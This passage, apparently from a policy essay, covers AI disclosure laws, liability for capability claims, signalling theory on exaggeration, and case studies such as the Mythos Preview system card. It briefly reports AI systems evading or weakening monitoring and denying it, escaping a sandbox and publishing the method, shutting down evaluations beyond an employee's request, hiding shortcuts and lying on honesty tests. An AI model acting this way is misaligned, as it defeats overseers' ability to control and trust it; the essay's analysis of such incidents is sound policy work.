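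Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 only makes developers disclose their intentions. That is slightly too harsh, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the penalty matters only if someone outside the company learns of the breach.

Incident reports could help with this, and SB 53 requires them within 15 days, but its narrow definition of a critical incident mostly requires that somebody has died or been injured. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have counted. One category that doesn't require injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it might fit, depending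 on whether the denial helped it evade the monitoring and how much danger the episode revealed.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York passed a stricter law, then rewrote it to resemble California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the version signed in March dropped a required yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new version keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, including new publication requirements, so New York could later demand test details that neither state requires now. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists the same ban on false statements as in California, with an exception for statements that are reasonable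 and made in good faith.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will check compliance with the law, which is narrower than checking whether every statement in a system card is true.

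The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, but companies that don't sign it still have to obey the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

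Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling keeps developers from picking only reassuring examples. The AI Office can also demand further information and fine a company for a misleading answer. The public sees much less, since signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

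The duty to report incidents has already caused uncertainty. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI suggests this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. If so, OpenAI may not have broken any rule, but the regulator still missed information it could have used.

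### Alleged breaches

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53. Gallagher describes several cases in which companies allegedly broke their own frameworks, two of them after the law took effect.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity. In the introduction to its safety report, the company said it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended certain safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found the wording clear.

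A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable. It might first have to decide whether the *Preparedness Framework* or the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts.

The same month, Google updated a Gemini 3 mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but if Gallagher is right, users had the new model for a week without a public report on its risks.

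The xAI case dates from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI had announced that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how a law can change what companies promise. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed this framework. If other companies do the same, the law will make their least ambitious promises enforceable and leave the detailed ones voluntary.

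Strict promises can also distort safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, because a different finding could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. A law with binding thresholds would put every developer under the same pressure, which is a good reason to combine them with outside testing.

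### Advertising and puffery

General consumer law covers many capability claims that SB 53 does not. In the United States, a company must have evidence for an objective advertising claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company has none. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%. The company had developed the detector for academic writing, so the 98% claim lacked external validity as well as supporting evidence.

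Courts excuse puffery, which is a claim so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was opinion on its own. It became a misleading claim of fact when the chain used it alongside advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

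On this reasoning, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably puffery on its own, but a court might treat it as a factual claim if it appeared above a table ranking the model against its rivals. The law thus gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague. A precise statement such as "82% in one attempt" can lead to a lawsuit if it is false, while a vaguer and more flattering one may be safe because it has no agreed meaning.

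Competitors can sue over false advertising too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained very little of either juice. A jury later sided with Coca-Cola. AI developers have the expertise to sue one another over such claims, but they may hesitate if their own charts would fail the same scrutiny.

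### Statements to investors

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers. It found that Delphia had claimed to use AI to analyze clients' data when it did not, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid $400,000 in total without admitting or denying the findings. These were fairly easy cases, and it would be harder to show that a developer misled investors by comparing its own majority-vote score with a rival's score from a single attempt.

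US securities law forbids false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, including those of private companies. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by omitting an important fact. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule. A developer that writes "our model passed its safety tests" may therefore have to disclose a test the model failed, while a developer that never discusses safety tests may not have to.

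In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can be misleading and create liability if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. A company that says "We believe the risk is low" might be liable under this rule if its own testers had advised the opposite and it did not disclose that.

A company that goes public files a registration statement about its business and risks, and investors can sue the company over an important false statement in it without proving intent to deceive. After the listing, the company must publish regular reports that its top executives certify. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, according to Fortune, so a claim about Claude in its registration statement carries more legal risk than the same words in an earlier launch post. But these rules protect investors,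 and a developer could describe its finances and commercial risks accurately while telling the public little about how it tested a model for biological risk.

### Federal proposals

No US federal law yet requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, but they differ mainly in how much control they would give the government. The SAFE AI Act would change disclosure the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could compare a developer's claims with its records instead of relying on its summaries.

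None of the three would override stronger state laws. The White House, by contrast, wants Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress followed them, developers could lose their duties under SB 53 without gaining new ones.

### Three gaps in disclosure laws

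*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes three ways disclosure laws fail. Its examples concern training data, particularly AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers to summarize the data used to train generative AI systems. The same weaknesses could affect laws on safety claims.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it requires companies to publish. People may want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information, but AB 2013 requires only a general statement about whether the data include personal information. To answer that question, a company would have to let people search the training data. SB 53 has a similar gap, since a summary of a risk assessment can leave out what readers need to judge the assessment's conclusion.

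The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. Nutrition labels, a popular model for AI disclosures, have had this problem for decades. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and would most likely be enforced through California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 names an enforcer and sets higher penalties, but AI safety claims are much harder to check than vitamin content.

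The impact gap remains even if companies disclose everything accurately, because people may not understand the information or may have no better product to switch to. American home buyers can face about 50 disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. The paper therefore recommends writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can explain them to others, an approach that suits long system cards. It also recommends a common format, which would help these readers compare companies.

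### What vendors told public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies selling AI to local governments write when a buyer asks them standard questions. The questions come from the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local agencies. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Two reviewers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

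Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score on this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way to measure performance. Some of the others gave figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare the results.

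The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes the forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors saw them as advertising. They also worried that competitors would learn their methods. Many had built their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and could not answer questions about the original training data. The coalition mostly checked whether forms were complete and left each agency to judge the answers.

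Supporters of binding rules can cite these findings as evidence that voluntary disclosure doesn't work. But vendors already had to submit the form to join the coalition, and their answers were still uninformative. A law that asks for a "summary" could get equally vague answers. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to mandatory disclosure, though they did not test this. The vendors they studied were also mostly small firms, whereas a large developer knows how it trained and tested its own model and has the staff to write it up. So the results are better evidence about how to word a question than about whether OpenAI or Google would obey a law. A specific question such as "How many attempts did the model get at each task?" is harder to answer with marketing than a general one such as "How do you measure performance?"

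### Small developers and compelled speech

Perault objects in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure laws hurt startups, which have to take staff away from their products to avoid costly errors in their reports. Large companies can give the same work to big legal teams, so the rules may protect them from competition. The article comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules. The point about fixed costs is still sound, especially if each state requires a different report.

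The objection has little force against SB 53's main duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts that overlap with the fact sheet Perault proposes instead, which would include the release date and supported languages. Startups have more reason to object to AB 2013, which has no revenue threshold and also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

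Perault would also let a law require developers to disclose scores on well-established benchmarks, as long as the scores were uncontroversial and easy to produce. Customers could compare these scores fairly only if the law also required developers to disclose the test conditions.

Perault's other objection is that the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts more readily accept a duty to publish plain facts about a product than a duty to give an opinion. A federal appeals court blocked California rules that would have made companies assess risks to children online and report on how they moderate controversial content. Perault argues that forcing AI developers to speculate about future harms would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

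If courts agreed, the risk assessment would be the most vulnerable part of SB 53's transparency report as well as the most informative, because it is partly a judgment rather than a plain fact like a release date. California could reply that it asks large developers only to summarize assessments they have made under their own frameworks, although the law also requires them to have a framework. Developers have begun to challenge disclosure rules in court. xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets about its training data, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*.

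## Are truthful claims believed when rivals exaggerate?

Laws on false statements do not cover many benchmark scores and voluntary promises, so readers have to judge how much to believe. If they expect exaggeration, they may discount an honest developer's claims too and underestimate its model. Economists study this problem with games in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on what the sender says.

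### Cheap talk

Cheap talk means statements that a speaker can make without penalty and nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker who wants to seem better than they are can't credibly report an exact value but can sometimes credibly report a range.

Suppose AI models have a quality between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and each developer wants readers to rate its model 10 points above the truth. If readers believed exact claims, a developer with a model at 60 would claim 70. But readers can still believe a developer that says only whether its model is below or above 30. They would rate models in the lower grade at 15 and models in the upper grade at 65, the average of each. A developer with a model at exactly 30 wants a rating of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Developers with worse models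 prefer the lower grade and those with better models prefer the upper one, so no developer gains by lying about its grade.

In this example, each grade has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so readers have the most trouble telling good models apart. If developers wanted only 2 extra points, they could use five grades, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. With a bias of 25 points or more, readers would learn nothing from the grades.

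A developer in this game doesn't have to lie, because, as Sobel points out, it can say "above 30", which is true but incomplete. Readers would learn just as much if every developer in the upper grade claimed a perfect 100, because they would know what the claim meant. The theory of cheap talk can therefore explain why claims are vague, but not why developers exaggerate instead of using other words.

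### Lying costs and inflated language

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying that grows with the size of the misstatement. The cost can come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a person's dislike of lying. An AI developer may also lose customers who discover the truth. Kartik shows that senders with such costs will nearly always overstate, and that readers will expect this and discount their claims. One of Kartik's examples is a stock analyst whose employer does business with the company under review. The employer wants a favorable report, but the analyst's pay and reputation also depend on accuracy.

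The mathematics is simplest on a scale without ends, which Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied. Let x be the true quality of a model, m the quality its developer reports, and r the rating readers give it. Readers want r to equal x, and their loss is (r − x)². The developer's loss is

(r − x − b)² + k(m − x)²,

where b is how far above the truth it wants its rating to be and k is the intensity of its lying cost.

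Take b = 10 and k = 2. If readers believed every claim, the developer's best choice would be to overstate by 3.3 points, because a larger lie would hurt it more than it helped. Readers who noticed would subtract 3.3 points. The developer would then overstate by 4.4 points to offset some of that, readers would subtract 4.4, and so on. In general, if readers subtract d, the best overstatement is (b + d)/(1 + k). The process settles when readers subtract exactly what the developer adds, which is b/k, or 5 points.

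| Developer with a model at 70 | Reports | Readers' rating | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates as readers expect | 75 | 70 | 150 |
| Tells the truth, but readers subtract 5 | 70 | 65 | 225 |
| Tells the truth, and readers believe it | 70 | 70 | 100 |

Every developer would be better off in the last row than in the first. But they can't stay there without some way to hold one another to the truth, because once readers believe all claims, each developer gains by exaggerating by 3.3 points. A developer that starts telling the truth alone is in the middle row, where its loss is highest.

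The exaggerated claim in the first row, "75", is a lie if the number has an accepted meaning, but readers still arrive at the right rating. The truthful claim, "70", leaves them with a false belief. By Sobel's definition, a developer that says "70" while expecting readers to conclude 65 is being deceptive, since "75" would have led them to the truth. Few people would accuse it of dishonesty, though, and it could avoid the problem by publishing evidence that readers don't need to mark down.

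A developer with a higher lying cost does better if readers know about it. With k = 10, the overstatement and the markdown both fall to 1 point, so a developer whose model is at 70 claims 71 and gets a rating of 70. If readers instead mistake this developer for an ordinary one and subtract 5, its best claim is about 71.4, which gets a rating of 66.4. Being more honest than its rivals then lowers its rating by almost 4 points.

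The same calculation applies to a market in which some developers never exaggerate. Suppose half of them always tell the truth, and readers can't tell which half and consider all levels of quality equally likely. The other half will overstate by 4 points, and readers will subtract 2 from every claim. An honest developer with a model at 70 gets a rating of 68, while an exaggerating rival with an equally good model gets 72. Readers partly believe truthful claims, and the rival benefits from the trust that honest developers create.

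Truthful claims can be harder to believe when the results are extraordinary. Kartik and colleagues describe a theory by the economist Blanes in which the true values follow a bell curve and the sender may not be truthful. The higher the value the sender claims, the more the receiver doubts that the sender is telling the truth. A developer that has made a large advance would therefore face more doubt than one reporting a small improvement.

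Reputation can help if the same developer makes claims many times. Kartik and colleagues cite work by Wojciech Olszewski in which senders always tell the truth if they care enough about seeming honest and receivers have some information of their own to check the claims against. But they also cite an earlier theory by Sobel in which a sender whose interests are opposed to the receiver's tells the truth at first to build credibility and later exploits it. A good record is therefore less reassuring when a developer stands to gain far more from its next claim than from any earlier one, for instance just before it sells shares to the public.

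### Scales with a top

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and risk labels stop at "very low". Kartik proves that if a scale has a top, and no claim would bring the best senders a smaller penalty than the truth, readers can't distinguish all senders, however high the penalty for lying. To be distinguished, each developer has to claim more than the ones below it, and eventually there is nothing higher to claim.

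With b = 10 and k = 2 on a quality scale from 0 to 100, and all levels of quality equally likely, a developer with a model at 90 still claims 95, and readers rate the model at 90. But every developer with a model above about 92.6 claims 100, and readers rate all of these models at the group's average quality, about 96.3. A developer with a perfect model truthfully claims 100, but readers rate the model almost 4 points too low. With k = 10, only developers with models above about 98.4 all claim 100.

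Superlatives have the same problem, because no developer can claim more than "most aligned". A developer with a large lead and one with a tiny or imaginary lead will use the same phrase. Tests can also stop distinguishing between the best models, even when nobody is exaggerating. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it used from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in each of ten trials. The company said Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models, and gave more weight to finding flaws in real software, where there is no maximum score.

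### Credulous readers

Some readers take claims at face value. Kartik and colleagues point to evidence that investors differ systematically in how they respond to the same stock recommendation, which suggests that some don't account for the analyst's interests. People who read only a headline about an AI model may also take its claims at face value.

Suppose a developer can lie without penalty, a share of readers believes everything it says, and it wants the average rating of its model to be b points too high. Kartik and colleagues show that it will overstate by b divided by that share. If half of all readers are credulous and b is 10, the overstatement is 20 points. Skeptical readers subtract the 20 and rate the model correctly, while credulous readers rate it 20 points too high, so the average is 10 points too high. If only a fifth are credulous, the overstatement rises to 50 points, because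 the developer has to mislead each of them more to raise the average by the same amount.

That result depends on a scale with no upper limit and no lying cost. If half of the readers are credulous and the earlier lying cost of k = 2 applies, the overstatement falls to 10/(2 + 0.5), or 4 points. Without credulous readers it was 5 points but misled nobody, whereas now half of the readers are wrong by 4 points.

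Credulous readers also give a developer less reason to reduce its own bias. When all readers are skeptical, bias only makes a sender harder to believe, so the sender would gain by reducing it. Kartik and colleagues apply this to financial firms, which could separate the staff who recommend stocks from the staff who do business with the companies that issue them. If some investors are credulous, a firm may prefer to keep the two together because it profits from misleading those investors. AI developers could likewise give their test teams control over published results, but they have less reason to do so if much of the public believes the marketing.

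### How much people lie in experiments

If lying had no downside, anyone who expected to gain from a lie would tell it. Kartik cites several experiments in which people were more honest than that. In the best known, published by the economist Uri Gneezy in 2005, one player knew how much each of two options would pay both players. The first player sent the second a message about which option would pay the second player more, and the second player then chose without seeing the amounts.

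| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Other player's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the selfish option when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

The last column comes from a comparison in which people directly decided who got what. Many more of them chose the selfish option there, so generosity alone can't explain senders' honesty. In a 2006 study of a game like Sobel and Crawford's, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found overcommunication, meaning that receivers learned more from senders than the theory of cheap talk predicts.

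These results support Kartik's assumption that people are reluctant to lie even when nobody can punish them. They are weaker evidence about companies. The participants played for a few dollars, and the share who lied tripled when the possible gain rose from $1 to $10 and the harm stayed the same. A developer may gain billions from a good reputation. Many people also shape its claims, and an employee who would never invent a score may be comfortable choosing the most flattering of five true ones. A company's reluctance to lie therefore probably depends more on who can catch it than on how its staff feel about lying.

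### The Mythos Preview system card

Readers differed in how they discounted the claims in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the model was the best-aligned it had released but "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any of them. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

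Anthropic illustrated the risk with failures by early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Another time, an employee asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for all users. Anthropic said it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let employees use them. It also disclosed oversights, found late in its testing, that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

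In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities. He argued that the company had publicly demonstrated many bugs, that the largest technology and security firms were cooperating with it, and that a false claim would quickly backfire. In Kartik's terms, he thought Anthropic's lying cost was high because its partners would find out. In *Claude Mythos #2*, he challenged skeptics to use other models to find new flaws as serious as those Mythos Preview had found, with similar time and budget.

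Others saw Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos as a sales pitch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus at first credited the company with "admirable restraint" for holding the model back, but his *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* also quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. A day later, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote, "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". According to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the announcement "BS from self-delusion", and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that its language was vague and that it lacked the metrics needed to verify it.

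#### Caveats as ammunition

Some of the critics' best evidence came from Anthropic itself. In one test, the model had 250 trials, starting from 50 groups of crashes, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic reported that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and it published results from a second version of the test that removed them. It also explained that the test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

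Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, says a security blog used this to call the card pure marketing. The blog pointed out that the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to about 4% without the two flaws. Marcus likewise objected that the model's task was easier than a real attacker's because some protections were off.

Both objections are fair to readers who had seen only the headline figure. But the 4% is a poor measure of the model's overall ability, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and the model was very good at finding the two best ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could exploit four different flaws, while its predecessor could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. If Anthropic had published only the 72.4%, critics would have had less to quote. A developer that reports its caveats may therefore have its claims discounted more than one that hides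 them, at least by readers who treat every caveat as an admission of fault.

Readers also disagreed about how much to discount a claimed number. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. According to Ta Nea, the technology site Tom's Hardware later clarified that people had reviewed only about 198 of the findings. The true number of flaws could be far higher, so a reader who replaces "thousands" with 198 may be making a larger error than one who believes the original claim.

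The company AISLE reproduced one of the model's finds with eight much cheaper models, including one with only 3.6 billion parameters. This is good evidence that other models could detect the flaw, but weaker evidence that they would have found it themselves, because searching is easier when someone already knows there is something to find. Mowshowitz wanted such comparisons to use identical prompts that don't hint at the answer.

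#### Which way the developer exaggerates

Kartik's theory assumes that everyone knows which way the sender wants to push the reader's belief, but this wasn't true for Mythos Preview. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release makes it look less safe, which seems to go against the developer's interests, but also more capable, which may attract customers and investors. Readers took the warning as candor if they thought Anthropic was promoting the model's safety, and as a boast if they thought it was promoting its capability.

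Holding back a product is usually more convincing than a warning because it costs money. But Planet Earth and Beyond cites a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with its own reasons to exaggerate, described Anthropic as short of computing power. If that was true, Anthropic gave up less revenue than it seemed to, since it could not have served many more customers.

There was a similar disagreement over a footnote in the card, where Anthropic wrote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to hold the model back. In the LessWrong discussion *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*, one reading was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only mean that the danger was specific to cybersecurity and outside the policy's scope, and the footnote is compatible with both readings.

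The technology writer Om Malik also objected to the tone. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), he notes that a myth, in the original Greek sense, is a story people receive rather than verify, and he describes Anthropic's style as authority posing as confession. Checking the confessions can't test his objection, because they could all be accurate and still make readers less critical of everything else Anthropic says.

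Alignment researchers had a different complaint. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that Anthropic could truthfully claim new high scores on its alignment tests, but not that the model was its most aligned, because a capable model can work out what its examiners want to see. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Anthropic had only superficially trained away warning signs before calling the model its best-aligned. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied to Soares that the card had made it relatively clear that such methods would not be enough for superintelligent AI, though his earlier drafts had been blunter. So even readers who believed every test result disagreed about whether Anthropic's summary of them was honest.

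Mike Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, thought the truth was probably between hype and appropriate caution. He had heard from people in the industry that the model was good and useful but "not magical". His view seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence from April. Patched flaws are hard to fake, so they deserve little or no skepticism. The partners' support deserves some, because Anthropic had promised $100 million in free use of the model. Predictions about what attackers would do with the model deserve more.

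A reader who trusts a developer on one claim may distrust it on the next. In November, Mowshowitz titled his discussion of whether Mythos 5.2 could dramatically speed up AI research "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He was again reading an Anthropic document about the same kind of model, but this time the claim rested on the company's judgment, and outsiders had evidence against it.

### Google's account of its own mistake

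In October 2026, Google reported that an accidental penalty had made a model less open about its shortcuts. Outsiders could not check this account, so by the strict definition it was little more than cheap talk. But a company that wants to look careful has no obvious reason to invent a mistake, so readers who normally discount Google's claims don't need to discount this one.

Google benefited from the disclosure by presenting the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It may also have gained credibility. If readers think low claims are more likely to be truthful, as in Blanes's theory, admitting a mistake makes a developer look more honest, and some of that trust may carry over to its other claims.

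Other developers can still use the account to avoid the same error, whatever Google's motives were. But Google chose to publish this episode, and readers don't know how many others it left out. A regular report on all training errors above a certain size would be better evidence of candor, because Google couldn't select only the errors with a convenient lesson.

Anthropic made a comparable admission in September, when it raised its rating of alignment risk. Google's mistake was in the past, but Anthropic's new rating applied to a model it was launching the same day, so the admission could have cost it sales.

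### Promises made alone

A promise requires little of a company until the time comes to keep it. Suppose a developer promises to pause training if its model becomes too dangerous, a pause would cost it $500 million, and breaking the promise would cost it $100 million in lost trust and business. A reader who knows both figures should expect the developer to break the promise. The developer may have been sincere, but its promise is reliable only for pauses that cost less than $100 million.

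Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came under this kind of pressure before February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. According to Gallagher, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Anthropic's stated reason, that its competitors were racing ahead, is legitimate, because the public may be no safer if a cautious developer pauses and a less cautious one takes its place. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so it could have considered this then. Readers can fairly conclude that even when a developer's promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, the developer will keep it only as long as competition allows.

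In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes other changes to its policy. It must still say whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but it no longer calls them AI Safety Levels. It puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk, which it publishes in regular risk reports. This may give readers a fuller picture than a yes or no for each threshold, but it also makes a broken promise harder to recognize, because honest people can disagree about an overall judgment.

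The card contains a smaller example of the same difficulty, involving a threshold for models that can "significantly help" experts create new biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making experts more productive in general. It said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. The explanation is plausible, since a threshold that many older models had crossed would be of little use. But readers learned what Anthropic meant only when a model was close enough to the threshold for the wording to matter.

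Two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Its new policy had become a poor guide to what the company would do, in this case because the company was more cautious than the policy required.

xAI kept the wording of its limit on lying in the MASK test but exempted its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had far exceeded it. According to Gallagher, xAI had published the framework containing this limit only a week earlier, six months after its own deadline. A draft from February 2025 had consisted largely of placeholders.

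The exemption is partly reasonable, because a programmer may care more about whether code runs than about how the model answers questions under pressure. But Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A programmer also relies on such a model to report truthfully whether its code passed the tests. Whatever the risk, a promise is worth less if the company decides which models it covers after seeing their scores.

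Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, which meets the limit of 50%, but a score so close to the limit is hard to interpret. xAI may have made the model more honest in general, or it may have trained the model until it barely passed. Results on a different honesty test, which xAI had not used as a limit, would help readers tell which happened.

Neither company's record proves that unilateral promises are worthless. A developer can make its promises more reliable by making them more expensive to break. For example, it could sign contracts that let customers cancel for a refund if it releases a model without a specified test. It could also state in advance when it would drop a promise, including which actions by rivals would lead it to do so. Readers would then know the promise was conditional, and a later change would damage their trust less.

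### Measuring how far readers discount each developer

A commenter on Marcus's second post bet that a developer could stand out by being honest and avoiding hype entirely. Whether this would work depends on how readers treat each developer's claims, which researchers could measure with three numbers per developer: the scores it publishes, the scores outside testers get under the same conditions, and the scores readers expect after seeing the developer's claim but before seeing the outside result.

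| Average over many tests | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 71 | 75 |
| Score in outside tests | 70 | 70 |
| Score that readers expected | 66 | 70 |
| Overstatement | 1 | 5 |
| Readers' markdown | 5 | 5 |

B's exaggerations lead readers to apply the same markdown to both developers, so they rate B's models correctly and A's 4 points too low. If readers expected 70 from A as well, that would show they had learned from its record, and the commenter would have a good case.

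The outside tests have to match the developer's conditions closely. Otherwise, researchers would mistake a difference in tools or the number of attempts for exaggeration. They would also need to include results that developers didn't advertise, to catch selective reporting.

Researchers could test whether readers react to the developer's name or to the claim itself by showing randomly chosen groups the same test report under different names. They would explain the experiment to participants afterwards. If people's estimates typically vary by about 15 points, a study would need roughly 220 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Customers, journalists and AI researchers should be sampled separately, because a few very skeptical experts could lower the average enough to hide that most people believed the claim too readily.

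Safety claims are harder to study because nobody can observe the true risk of a catastrophe. Researchers could instead use claims with measurable results, such as how often a model leaves its sandbox, and ask readers to predict what an outside tester would find. They could also ask readers how likely a developer is to keep each promise by a certain date, and compare the answers with what happens. If insurers began to charge customers different premiums depending on whose model they use, those premiums would be useful too, because an insurer that believes the wrong developer loses money.

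## Do common reporting standards make claims comparable?

Readers can measure how far a developer exaggerates only if outsiders test its models under matching conditions, and comparing two developers also requires matching conditions. AI companies could agree on what a test report must state, on which tests to run, or on one number that sums up a model's ability. If two developers both state how many attempts their models had, readers may learn that one score comes from a single attempt and the other from ten, but they still won't know which model is better. If both run the same test in the same way, readers can compare the models on that test. To say which model is more capable overall, readers need an agreed measure of overall ability.

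### What a report must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
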